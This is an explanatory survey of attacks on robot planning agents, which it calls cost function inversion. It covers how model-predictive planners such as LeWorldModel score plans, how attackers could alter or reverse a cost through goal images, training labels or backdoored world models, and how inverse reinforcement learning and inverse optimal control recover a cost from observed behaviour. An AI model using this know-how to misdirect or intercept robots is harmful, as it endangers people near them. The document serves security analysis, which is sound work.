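# Cost function inversion as an attack on planning agents

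## How a planning agent uses its cost function, and where it can be attacked

Cost function inversion is a loosely defined name for attacks on AI systems that plan. A planning agent, such as a robot arm that has to put a cup on a shelf, predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, uses a cost function to give each outcome a number, and carries out the plan with the lowest number. Control engineers usually talk about costs. People who work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) usually talk about rewards, which are costs with the opposite sign, so the agent maximizes them.

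The cost function determines whether the robot puts the cup on the shelf or on the floor. The cameras, the predictions and the search for a good plan would work equally well for either outcome. Someone who works out the cost function can therefore anticipate what the agent will do, and someone who changes the function or its inputs can make a competent robot pursue the wrong outcome.

### The planning loop

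The agent needs a world model to predict the results of its actions. This is a learned model that takes the current state of the environment and an action and predicts the next state. Researchers usually train world models on recordings. For example, the world model in Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from about 62 hours of video and arm positions, with no labels for the task or whether the arm completed it.

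A smaller system is easier to follow through. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a world model that trains on a single graphics card in a few hours. One of their test tasks, Push-T, is a simulated table on which the agent pushes a T-shaped block until it lies the way it does in a picture. The loop runs like this:

1. An encoder network turns the current camera image into an embedding, a list of 192 numbers that summarises the scene. It does the same to the picture of the desired outcome, which gives the goal embedding.
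2. The planner proposes a batch of candidate action sequences.
3. For each sequence, the world model takes the current embedding and the first action and predicts the next embedding. That prediction goes back in with the second action, and so on up to the planning horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead.
4. The cost function scores each predicted outcome.
5. The agent carries out the first part of the cheapest plan.
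6. The camera takes a new image and the loop starts again.

Control engineers call this model-predictive control (MPC) and were applying it to industrial plants in the 1970s. Systems differ in how much of a plan they run before taking a new observation. V-JEPA 2 runs only the first action, as does *ORD-WM* (2026), a model of how rigid objects move when a robot handles them. Maes and colleagues run the whole five-step plan, which covers 25 time steps in the simulator.

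Replanning is good at correcting prediction errors. If the block slips, the next image shows where it went, and the next plan starts from there. But replanning can't correct a wrong cost, because every new plan minimises the same one. An attacker who tampers with the camera has to keep tampering for as long as the robot takes new images, whereas a false goal image affects every plan in the task, because the encoder typically processes it only once, at the start.

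Not every agent with a world model plans this way. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planning with a model from learning from imagination, where the model generates practice runs to train a policy (a network that maps observations directly to actions). Once trained, the policy may never use the world model again. A change to the cost function affects such a policy only through training, while a planner acts on the change at its next step.

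### One round of the search

LeWorldModel's cost function fits on one line:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

Here ẑ_H is the embedding that the world model predicts for the end of the plan, H steps ahead, and z_g is the embedding of the goal picture. Each embedding is a list of 192 numbers, and C is the sum of the squared differences between them. The cost is zero when the two embeddings are identical. The formula has no term for time, effort or danger, or for anything that happens between the first step and the last. A plan that knocks something over on the way has no higher cost than a careful one, unless the damage shows up in the final embedding.

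The planner has to find a low-cost plan, but it can't try every plan, because actions are continuous and there are infinitely many sequences. LeWorldModel searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM). In each round, CEM draws 300 action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, which starts with a mean of zero and a variance of one. The world model predicts where each sequence ends up, and the cost function assigns each a cost. CEM keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest costs and discards the rest. The mean and spread of those 30 define the distribution for the next round. If nearly all of them begin by moving the pusher left, most of the next 300 will too.

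On Push-T, the search runs for up to 30 rounds, so choosing one plan can require scoring 9,000 candidates. The full search takes under a second. The final plan is the mean of the last distribution. Maes and colleagues note that CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan overall and gets harder to use as the number of action variables grows.

CEM uses the costs only to sort the plans, so an attacker just needs to give a bad plan a lower cost than the good ones. The search also favours plans with the lowest predicted cost, even where the world model is wrong. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Back on Track* that implausible actions take a world model outside its training data and produce errors that a search can exploit. They sample candidates around the action that an already trained policy would take, in directions that are common in its recorded behaviour. They say this reduces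 the exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

The cost surface is the predicted cost of every candidate plan. *V-JEPA 2* plots a small part of one, showing the predicted cost of moving a robot arm by various amounts when the correct movement was 10 centimetres in one direction. The lowest point was in the right direction but at about half the distance. This error came from an imperfect model rather than an attack, and with repeated replanning the arm still got within 4 centimetres of its target. The cost surface depends on the cost function, the world model and the inputs, so an attacker can shift its lowest point by changing any of them.

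### What such planners do in 2026

*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) traces the line of work from PETS, which planned with several learned models at once, through PlaNet, which planned from camera images, to TD-MPC2, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. The recent systems mostly move objects with robot arms in laboratories and simulators.

The largest is probably *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, then gave a real robot arm a single picture of the finished task. Using CEM to plan, the biggest model succeeded at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place tasks. The year before, V-JEPA 2 succeeded at 80% of pick-and-place tasks with a cup and 65% with a box, but it also had two pictures of the intermediate stages, so the lower score doesn't mean RoboJEPA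 is worse. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to choose each action, while RoboJEPA takes several seconds to produce a multi-step plan, with the robot connected to a cluster of graphics processors.

Other systems are faster or more reliable on their own tasks. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports 85 successes in 100 trials from a goal picture and 94 from a typed instruction, at 1.2 seconds per planning call. The arm also completed 11 of 15 sequences of four typed instructions. Crosby and colleagues use another policy to drive the arm and the planner only when progress stalls, which raised success on a real arm from 40% to 60%. Their planning cycle takes 108 milliseconds, fast enough to run while the robot is moving. In *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), an industrial arm lines up a wrench with a nut after training entirely in simulation.

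For now, a successful attack on any of these would mostly result in a dropped cup or a badly placed wrench. But these are real robots, and their planners receive goals and costs through channels that outsiders could plausibly tamper with.

### Where the cost can live

LeWorldModel's cost is a fixed formula that takes a picture as input. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA use nearly the same formula, but with absolute differences instead of squared ones. In these systems the picture alone specifies the task, so whoever controls the picture controls the goal. The typed instructions in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* play the same role.

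An engineer can also write the cost by hand. *MoRE* (2026), which plans how a real robot should push boxes and pose a soft toy, represents the goal as a cloud of points in space. Its cost is the Chamfer distance between the predicted cloud and the target, which combines the distances from every point in each cloud to the nearest point in the other. A hand-written cost for a delivery robot might add up travel time, energy use and closeness to people, each with its own weight. An attacker would need access to the code, the weights or the target.

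A third possibility is to learn the cost from people's judgements. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a reward model fitted to human preferences scores the predicted futures. Crosby and colleagues use a simpler signal, a label marking each recorded attempt as a success or a failure. In their simulated tests, a network learns from about 200 attempts per task to output a value between −1 and +1 that falls as the robot gets closer to finishing. The planner minimises the sum of these values along the predicted path. Because the cost is estimated from data rather than written by hand, an attacker who can change the labels could alter the cost.

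Planners often combine these arrangements. *Beyond Policy Alignment* builds on the TD-MPC family of planners, which plan a short distance ahead and use a learned value function to estimate the reward after the plan ends. Part of each plan's score is therefore an estimate of a future the planner hasn't simulated.

Some designs predict a safety cost separately from the reward, as in the general definition of a world model in Wang and colleagues' survey. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, argue that attackers can exploit this separation. If someone corrupts only the safety cost, the agent keeps completing its tasks while committing more and more safety violations, and a test that counts completed tasks will miss the attack. Yann LeCun's 2022 design for autonomous machines keeps part of the cost fixed so that training can't change it.

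### A robot with three routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination in three ways. For each, its world model predicts a travel time in minutes and a risk score. Its cost function is time + 2 × risk.

| Route | Time | Risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 3 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Detour | 7 | 1 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| Long way | 11 | 0 | 11 + 0 = 11 |

The robot takes the detour. It has only three plans, so it can score them all without CEM. With a weight of 2 on risk, the robot will accept up to two extra minutes to avoid one unit of risk. The detour is therefore better than the direct route, but the long way adds too much time for the risk it avoids.

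The world model predicts the times and risks from the inputs, and the cost function is only the formula applied to them. An attacker could change the robot's route by altering either the predictions or the formula. A small change could be enough, because the detour beats the direct route by only one point.

### What "cost function inversion" means

The phrase "cost function inversion" appears in *The Billion-Dollar Bet on World Models*, a web article by Failure-First, a project that builds adversarial tests for AI systems. The article discusses how the project's experience of attacking chatbots carries over to agents with world models. It lists cost function inversion, physical adversarial examples and planning loop manipulation as three kinds of attack that have no real counterpart in text, but it never defines cost function inversion.

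The phrase isn't one of the article's five categories of attack either. The closest is "cost module manipulation", which means making unsafe actions appear low-cost or safe ones high-cost. The example is a factory robot tuned for speed. It times its arm to sweep through a worker's position at the exact moment the world model predicts the worker will have stepped aside. Every step of the plan counts as safe, but the plan leaves no margin for a worker who hesitates. This is a good example of a badly designed cost, but it involves no attacker. Failure-First calls all of its categories hypothetical and says it has tested no world model.

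So the article supplies a name for these attacks, but evidence about them has to come from other work, which usually uses different names. The basic idea is older than the article. In *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, Vemprala and Kapoor (2020) pointed out that an adversary in a robot's surroundings can directly affect the cost its trajectory planner minimises. They showed that this could make the planner fail or take much longer to find a path.

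"Inversion" can mean running a process backwards, from the result to whatever produced it, as in mathematics, or turning something upside down, as in ordinary speech. The attacks people have in mind also include changes to a cost that do neither, so it helps to distinguish three senses.

**Cost inference** is estimating an agent's cost function from its behavior. For example, an observer might watch which routes the delivery robot chooses and try to estimate how much weight it gives to risk. This doesn't change the robot's behavior.

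**Cost alteration** means changing the cost that a planner minimises, either directly or through its data, inputs or world model. If an attacker lowers the weight on risk from 2 to 1, the three routes have costs of 7, 8 and 11, and the robot takes the direct one.

**Cost reversal** is the special case of alteration in which the attacker flips the sign of the whole cost or of one of its terms. If the attacker flips only the risk term, the cost becomes time − 2 × risk. The routes' costs are now −2, 5 and 11. The robot takes the direct route again, but this time the route's risk lowers its cost.

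The last two changes produce the same behaviour in this example, even though one robot cares less about risk and the other seeks it out. If a robot goes the wrong way after an attack, that is evidence that its cost function was altered. To show that the cost function was reversed, an experimenter needs further evidence, such as an inspection of the function itself or a test in which the two robots would act differently.

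### Attackers, by what they can reach

Liu and colleagues sort attacks on agents with world models by the stage at which they enter, from the collection of training data to the agent's long-term memory and tools. One of their security goals, that a dangerous predicted future should never rank above a safe one, is closely related to cost function inversion. For attacks on the cost function, it is more useful to sort by what the attacker can access.

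| What the attacker can do | In the three-route example | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Watch behaviour | Records the robot's choices and estimates its weight on risk | Inference |
| Edit inputs | Makes the direct route look less risky than it is | Alteration |
| Edit training signals or data | Skews the examples from which the robot learns its weight on risk | Alteration, possibly reversal |
| Supply the model | Provides a world model that predicts no risk on the direct route when a certain sign is in view | Alteration |
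| Edit the cost itself | Rewrites the formula, for instance by turning the plus into a minus | Alteration or reversal |

The attack in the bottom row is the most direct and in some ways the least interesting, because someone who can rewrite the cost function inside a running robot can often command its motors too, and so has little need to alter the cost function. The exceptions are systems that read the weights or the goal from a settings file or receive them over a network, where they may be less protected than the motors.

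Researchers have tested the attacks in the middle rows on real planning software. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can edit images but can't change the model, the planner or the training data. This attacker misdirects LeWorldModel by making changes to the goal image that are too faint for a person to notice, but needs to read the encoder's weights, which in this case are public. The same paper describes work by Riaño and colleagues on an attacker who publishes a world model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The backdoor survives when the victim trains the model further.

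An attacker may also combine two kinds of access, observation and tampering. Watching the delivery robot does no harm by itself, but an attacker who learns from it that the robot gives risk a weight of 2 can work out how little tampering is needed. Hiding one unit of risk on the direct route lowers that route's cost from 10 to 8, below the detour's 9, so the robot takes the direct route.

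## Recovering a cost function from observed behaviour

Suppose an observer knows the travel time and risk of each of the delivery robot's three routes, and knows that its cost is time + w × risk, but doesn't know w. The direct route then costs 4 + 3w, the detour 7 + w and the long way 11. If the robot takes the detour, the detour can't cost more than either alternative:

7 + w ≤ 4 + 3w, so w ≥ 1.5

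7 + w ≤ 11, so w ≤ 4

So the robot's weight on risk is between 1.5 and 4 times its weight on time. The true value is 2, but 3 fits the observations equally well. Watching a hundred more trips wouldn't narrow the range, because a robot that always takes the lowest-cost route will take the detour every time.

A different choice would narrow the range. If the robot has to choose between saving three minutes and avoiding one unit of risk, it will save the three minutes, and the upper limit will fall from 4 to 3. An attacker who can create new choices, for instance by blocking a road, can keep narrowing the range.

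Now suppose the robot is less consistent and picks each route with a probability proportional to exp(−cost). It takes the direct route about 24% of the time, the detour 67% and the long way 9%. Under this rule, the logarithm of the ratio between two frequencies equals the difference between the two costs. If the unknown weights are a on time and b on risk, the frequencies give two equations:

ln(67/24) ≈ 1 = −3a + 2b

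ln(67/9) ≈ 2 = 4a − b

The solution is a = 1 and b = 2, so the ratio is 2, which is exact if the frequencies are unrounded. A real observer has to estimate the frequencies from a limited number of trips, but can still get close to the true ratio. If 100 trips split 30, 60 and 10, the same equations give a ratio of about 1.9.

A robot that makes mistakes reveals more about its cost function than one that doesn't. Its mistakes show how close the other routes were in cost to the best one, which an observer can't learn by watching a perfect planner.

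### Inequalities for every state

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this kind of reasoning to agents that make many decisions in a row. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies an agent that moves among states, such as the cells of a grid, and collects a reward in each. The observer knows the agent's policy and looks for rewards that would make that policy optimal.

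The method needs a table P_a for each action a, giving the probability of moving from any state to any other. It also needs the discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less. Let c be the list of unknown costs, one per state, and P_π the table of movements under the agent's own policy. The total cost the agent can expect from each state onwards is then

J = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ c

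where I is the identity matrix. The important point is that J is linear in c. If the policy is optimal, no other action can lead to a cheaper future, which means that for every action a

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ c ≤ 0

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives this form. The cost of the current state drops out because the agent incurs it whichever action it takes. Each row is an inequality like the two for the delivery robot. A 10 × 10 grid with four possible moves per cell gives 300 inequalities, one for each of the three rejected moves per cell.

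Usually many cost functions satisfy all the inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore choose, among the reward functions that fit, the one under which the agent's actions are better than the alternatives by the widest margin. They also limit the size of the rewards and penalise the sum of their absolute values. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. The result is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

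For the delivery robot, the detour's margin over its closest rival is widest at a weight of 7/3, or about 2.33, where both rivals cost 1.67 more than the detour. This estimate is fairly close to 2 only because of how the routes happen to be laid out. The robot's behaviour is equally consistent with weights of 2, 2.33 and 3.

An attacker would find it hard to learn the entire policy. Ng and Russell also give an algorithm for an observer who has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. Another algorithm, for large or infinite state spaces, treats the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, so the observer has to find a few weights rather than a separate reward for every state.

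All of these algorithms assume that the agent is optimising something. Krishnamurthy first tests this assumption using revealed preference, a method from economics. In the motivating example, a drone varies its movements to probe an enemy radar and records how the radar responds. The drone's movements correspond to prices, and the radar's responses to a shopper's purchases.

Suppose a shopper buys basket X on Monday although basket Y is cheaper, then buys Y on Tuesday although X is now cheaper. No consistent preference in which more is always better can explain both purchases. Afriat's theorem extends this check to any number of observations. The purchases fit some such preference exactly when a certain system of linear inequalities has a solution. N observations give about N² inequalities in 2N unknowns, and any solution yields a utility function that explains the data. Krishnamurthy recommends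 keeping the whole set of utility functions that fit, rather than a single best guess, and using it to predict the radar's next responses.

### Learning from imperfect choices

People and robots don't always take the lowest-cost path, and a single mistake can make the inequalities impossible to satisfy. Ziebart et al. instead treat the agent's behaviour as random in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each path has features f, such as its length or the types of road it uses. The agent follows a path with probability proportional to exp(−w·f), where w holds the unknown weights. The inconsistent delivery robot follows this rule.

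The maximum entropy method gets its name from how its formula is derived. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average features as the recorded paths. The method uses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those averages.

The fitting procedure is simple when actions have predictable outcomes. The observer guesses some weights, works out the average features they would produce, and compares these with the recorded averages. For example, suppose the observer first guesses that the delivery robot gives time and risk a weight of 1 each. The formula then predicts an average risk of 2.43 and an average time of 4.9 minutes per trip, but the recorded averages are 1.40 and 6.6 minutes. The real robot takes less risk and more time than predicted, so the observer raises the weight on risk, lowers the weight on time and tries again. The averages eventually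 match when the weights are 2 for risk and 1 for time. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxis in Pittsburgh. They learned how much drivers disliked various kinds of road segment and used the model to recommend routes that included some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. The drivers knew nothing about the formula, so the method can be useful even when the assumed randomness is only approximately right.

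The formula is less clearly suited to a planner that uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM's choices vary from run to run, but it uses the cost only to rank candidates, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) also notes. There is therefore no reason to expect its mistakes to follow exp(−cost), and an observer who assumes they do could get precise but wrong weights.

### Solving the optimality conditions

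Control engineers call this problem inverse optimal control. They usually know how the machine moves and which quantities appear in its cost, so they only need to find the weights. One approach is to guess the weights, compute the best trajectory, compare it with the recorded one and repeat. This can be slow, and a faster approach is to solve for the weights using equations that every optimal trajectory must satisfy.

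The standard example is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the equations of motion are linear and the cost is quadratic:

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k

J = ½ x_NᵀH x_N + ½ Σ u_kᵀR u_k

Here x_k is the machine's state at step k, measured from its target, and u_k is the control input, such as a push from the motors. The matrices A and B describe how the machine moves. H is the weight on missing the target after N steps, and R is the weight on energy. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Control Input Inference of Mobile Agents under Unknown Objective*, list three conditions that an optimal trajectory must meet:

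1. u_k = −R⁻¹Bᵀλ_{k+1}
2. λ_k = Aᵀλ_{k+1}
3. λ_N = H x_N

The costate λ_k measures how much the remaining cost would change if the state at step k were slightly different. The third condition gives the costate at the end of the trajectory, the second determines its earlier values by working backwards from there, and the first relates it to the controls.

Suppose, for example, that a robot moves along a straight track and its position x, measured from its target, changes by u at each step, so A = B = 1. It plans four steps and minimises ½x₄² + ½r(u₀² + u₁² + u₂² + u₃²). The observer doesn't know r, the weight on energy, but records the robot's distances from the target as 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 metres.

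The final distance is 2, so λ₄ = 2 by the third condition. By the second condition, the costate is 2 at every other step too. The robot moved by −2 each time, so the first condition becomes −2 = −2/r, which gives r = 1. With a greater weight on energy, such as r = 4, the robot would have moved only 1.25 metres per step and finished 5 metres from the target, and the same calculation would have given 5/1.25 = 4.

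So one undisturbed trajectory is enough in this case, and the observer doesn't have to search. But doubling the weights on both distance and energy leaves the trajectory unchanged, so the observer must fix one weight and measure the other against it. If the recordings are noisy, the four steps will give slightly different answers, so the observer looks for the value of r whose optimal trajectory lies closest to the recordings.

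*Learning Objective Functions Incrementally by Inverse Optimal Control*, by Liang, Jin and Mou (2020), applies the same idea to nonlinear machines and to fragments of a trajectory. For each fragment that contains enough information, they eliminate the costate, which leaves linear equations in the weights. They tested this on a simulated two-link robot arm with five cost terms. Using only the first four time steps, they estimated one weight to be 325 times another, though the two should have been equal. When they added four steps from slightly later in the movement, they recovered all five weights correctly. Fragments near the end were often useless because the arm had almost stopped. On a simulated quadrotor with four cost terms, the largest error in any weight was 6%.

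These results come from perfect simulated data. Liang and colleagues leave noisy recordings and unknown equations of motion to future work. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) notes another weakness. The conditions guarantee only that the trajectory is locally optimal for the recovered cost, meaning it is better than similar trajectories but not necessarily the best.

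All of these methods rely on some knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes, but they differ in what else the observer needs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes planning as using a world model and a goal to get a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning as using a world model and a policy to get the goal.

| Method | What the observer needs to know | Assumption about the agent |
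|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | Transition probabilities, the discount factor, and the policy or recorded trajectories | It always takes a best action |
| Revealed preference | Each probe, the response to it, and the limits on the agent's choices | None at first, because the method tests for optimisation |
| Maximum entropy | Which paths were possible, their features, and which ones the agent took | It takes cheaper paths exponentially more often |
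| Inverse optimal control | The equations of motion, the terms in the cost, and recorded states (for some methods, also controls) | Its trajectory is optimal, apart from noise in the recordings |

### Predicting a mobile robot

Qu and colleagues designed their method with an attacker in mind. One robot drives to a target while an attacker records its positions, hoping to predict its path well enough to intercept it. The attacker knows A, B and the general form of the cost, but has to estimate the target, the weights and the number of steps N. This takes four stages:

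1. The attacker disturbs the robot, which replans from its new position. The two paths point towards the same target from different directions, so the attacker fits a line to each and finds where they cross.
2. Using several recorded trajectories, the attacker solves the optimality conditions for the weight on energy.
3. The attacker simulates the robot's path for different values of N. The mismatch with the recorded path falls as N approaches the true value and rises beyond it, so a binary search can find the best value quickly.
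4. With every part of the robot's problem filled in, the attacker solves it and reads off the robot's future moves.

In the simulation, the robot drove from (0, 0) to (6, 8), and the recorded positions had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The attacker estimated the target as (6.063, 8.086). From four trajectories, the attacker estimated the two energy weights as 0.577 and 0.524, when both were 0.5. After watching 10 steps of a new trip, the attacker correctly worked out that it would last 15 steps.

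The predictions for the last five steps were accurate, with an error that fell from 0.024 at the first to 0.003 at the last. A polynomial fitted to the same 10 positions had an error that grew from 0.036 to 0.361 over those steps. An error of 15% in one weight evidently did little harm, since the real robot and the attacker's model of it were heading for nearly the same place. But the comparison favours the attacker, who was given the exact equations of motion and the form of the cost, while the polynomial fit used neither.

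*Observation-based Optimal Control Law Learning with LQR Reconstruction* (Qu, He and Duan, 2023), a longer paper from the same group, adds a physical test with two small wheeled robots on a 5 by 3 metre platform. One robot carried building blocks to a box, while the other acted as the attacker. Ceiling cameras tracked both. The cost now had a third term, Q, for distance from the target during the trip, so the attacker had to estimate three weight matrices.

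In this version, the attacker first estimates how strongly the robot reacts to its distance from the target at each step. The strength of the reaction depends only on how many steps remain, so the attacker can line up recordings of different trips at their ends and combine them. The attacker then looks for weights that would produce those reactions. This version needs recordings that continue to the end of the trip, whereas the version without Q can use fragments.

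The attacker used four trajectories and estimated the target as (2973, 1989), when the true target was (3000, 2000). If the coordinates are in millimetres, as the size of the platform suggests, the error is about 3 centimetres. The estimated weights for the final distance, the distance along the way and energy were in the ratio of about 49 : 1 : 4.9, and the true ratio was 50 : 1 : 5. The attacker could then imitate the other robot's movements and predict its path, although Qu and colleagues only plot the predictions and don't report the prediction errors.

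This is good evidence that an observer can recover a cost function from a physical robot, but the experimenters programmed the victim to use exactly the kind of controller that the attacker assumed. The victim had two state variables and linear motion, and it faced no obstacles. Qu and colleagues mention nonlinear robots and obstacles as future work, and a delivery robot on a pavement would involve both.

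### Reconstructing rewards from trained policies

An attacker may also have a copy of the agent's policy, for instance if the agent is sold as a product. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) list inverse reinforcement learning among the methods for privacy attacks in their survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested one such attack in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* and pointed out that a reward function can contain private information, such as the ratings people give to a recommendation system.

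The test tasks were 24 versions of FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The grid is slippery, so the agent can't fully control which way it moves. Half of the grids were 5 × 5 and half were 10 × 10. Some cells were holes that sent the agent back to the start, and others gave high rewards.

Prakash and colleagues trained the agents with differential privacy, which adds noise to training so that a small change in the private data, here the reward function, has only a limited effect on the result. They tested eight combinations of learning algorithm and privacy technique. One used value iteration, which computes the best policy from a table of values. Four used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and three used PPO, which trains a network to choose actions directly. They ran each combination at nine privacy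 budgets, from very noisy to no added noise, and repeated every experiment 10 times, which took three weeks in total.

The attacker knew the environment and the learned policy, and used Ng and Russell's linear programme to reconstruct the reward of each cell. Prakash and colleagues then compared the reconstructed rewards with the originals in four ways. Three measured the distance between the two sets after scaling them to the same size: the sum of the absolute differences, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the largest absolute difference. The fourth counted the cells whose reward had changed sign.

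Four of the reconstructions, all for value iteration, appear as heatmaps. In one small grid, the attack clearly found a bar of obstacles on the right. In another, it found a rewarding path along the edges but also marked a dead-end corner as valuable. It picked out the rewarding blocks in one of the larger grids. In the other, the attack recovered little about the middle because the agent kept to the edges, and an observer can't learn much about the costs of places the agent has no reason to visit.

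The reconstructions were closest to the original rewards for value iteration, then PPO, then DQN, even though the agents performed about equally well. Adding more noise didn't consistently change the distances, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that these privacy techniques don't protect the reward. But the distances would be just as similar across noise levels if the reconstructions were equally poor at all of them. The experiment compares reconstructions from private policies with those from non-private ones, but not with guesses made without seeing the policy. The heatmaps are therefore better evidence than the distances that the attack recovered something real, but they cover only four cases.

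These are also small, discrete tasks. The largest grid has 100 cells, each with one unknown number, and the attacker knows exactly how the agent moves between cells. Prakash and colleagues expect the problem to be similar or worse on larger grids, but didn't test this.

### Replanning and learned world models

Model-predictive control makes cost inference harder, because the agent never completes a plan. Suppose the robot on the track still plans four steps ahead with r = 1, but replans after every step. Its distances from the target are now 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and 4.1 metres. An observer who mistakes these moves for a single four-step plan gets r ≈ 2 from the first step and r = 4 from the last.

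An observer who knows that the robot replans can do better. At each step the robot covers 1/(r + N) of the remaining distance, where N is the number of steps it plans ahead. The observer sees it cover a fifth each time, so r + N = 5. If the observer knows that N is 4, r must be 1. Without knowing N, the observer can't rule out other values, such as r = 2 and N = 3. Qu and colleagues avoid this problem because their robot works towards a fixed finishing time and replans only when something disturbs it.

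*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies controllers of exactly this kind, and cites earlier work that used inverse MPC to imitate trajectories and to infer how people keep their balance while sitting. Other recent work requires less prior knowledge. In *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) jointly recover the weights on energy, the state during the trip and the final state, whereas earlier methods mostly assumed the energy weight was known. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) examines when an observer can recover both the cost and the equations of motion from the same recordings. Recovering both would help an attacker who has never examined the machine, but so far the theory covers only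 linear systems with quadratic costs.

An attacker might also run the computer that does the planning. *RoboJEPA*, for example, already relies on a cluster of graphics processors, which an operator could rent from someone else. *Privacy Analysis of Affine Transformations in Cloud-based MPC* (2024) examines what a cloud server can still infer when a machine disguises its cost function and equations of motion with random transformations before sending them.

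*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) combines inverse reinforcement learning with a learned world model. A real robot learns a reward for pushing a cube to a goal and plans with a world model that it trains along the way. In 49 held-out test episodes, the learned reward was higher when the cube ended nearer the goal. The world model's error in predicting that reward was 7% of the reward's spread one step ahead and 43% seven steps ahead. So a learner doesn't need to start with the equations of motion. But this robot learns the reward to do the task itself, not to recover another planner's cost function.

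No published attack appears to have recovered the cost of a planner like LeWorldModel from its behaviour. In some ways this should be easier than the problems above, because the squared-distance formula is public and only the goal embedding, z_g, is unknown. Suppose the planner chooses a plan that leads to embedding p when it could have chosen one that leads to q. If p really has the lower cost, then

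2(q − p)·z_g ≤ ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

This inequality is linear in z_g, just as Ng and Russell's inequalities are linear in the reward. An attacker with a copy of the model and a view of the scene could simulate plans that the robot rejected and collect thousands of these inequalities, each ruling out some possible goals.

It is unknown whether this would work in practice. There are 192 numbers to find, and an attacker would learn little about most of them from plans that lead to similar outcomes. CEM sometimes misses the lowest-cost plan, which would make some of the inequalities false. On a task like Push-T, waiting to see where the robot leaves the block would also be much simpler. Inferring the goal embedding would mainly be useful to an attacker who needs to know the goal before the robot reaches it.

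## What a recovered cost leaves open, and what an attacker can do with it

An observer who sees the delivery robot take the detour learns only that the robot's weight on risk is between 1.5 and 4 times its weight on time. Observing new choices can narrow that range, but some differences between cost functions never affect behaviour. The remaining uncertainty matters to an attacker only if the cost functions that still fit the observations predict different outcomes for the attack.

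### Costs that behaviour can't tell apart

The simplest difference is scale. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the behaviour unchanged, as in the example of the robot on a track.

A robot that chooses routes at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × cost), reveals slightly more about its costs. Here β measures how consistently the robot picks low-cost routes. An observer who knows β can work out the scale of the costs from how often the robot picks each route. An observer who doesn't know β can't tell doubled costs from a doubled β.

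CEM reveals less, since it uses the cost only to rank plans. Taking the square root of every plan's cost would leave the best 30 plans unchanged. So nobody could learn from LeWorldModel's behaviour whether it minimises the squared distance to the goal embedding or the distance itself.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it as a way to give a learning agent extra rewards without changing what it should do. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. The cost of moving from s to s′ with action a then becomes

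c′(s, a, s′) = c(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Entering a state with a high potential costs extra, and leaving it gives a refund. Along a path from s₀ to s_T, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the path. All plans start from the same state, so the leftover Φ(s₀) is the same for each. The other leftover term is zero if every path finishes in a state with zero potential, and it shrinks towards zero if the task never ends, so the plans keep their order in both cases.

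For example, suppose the detour costs 9 points, 5 before the robot reaches a certain square and 4 after. If that square has a potential of 3 and there is no discounting, the two parts cost 8 and 1. The total is still 9, so the robot's choices don't reveal which version it uses.

According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any change to the cost function other than positive scaling or potential shaping can make the agent choose badly in some environment. But an observer usually watches only one environment, and many other changes leave the agent's behavior there the same. For example, raising the delivery robot's weight on risk from 2 to 3 is neither scaling nor shaping, but the robot still takes the detour.

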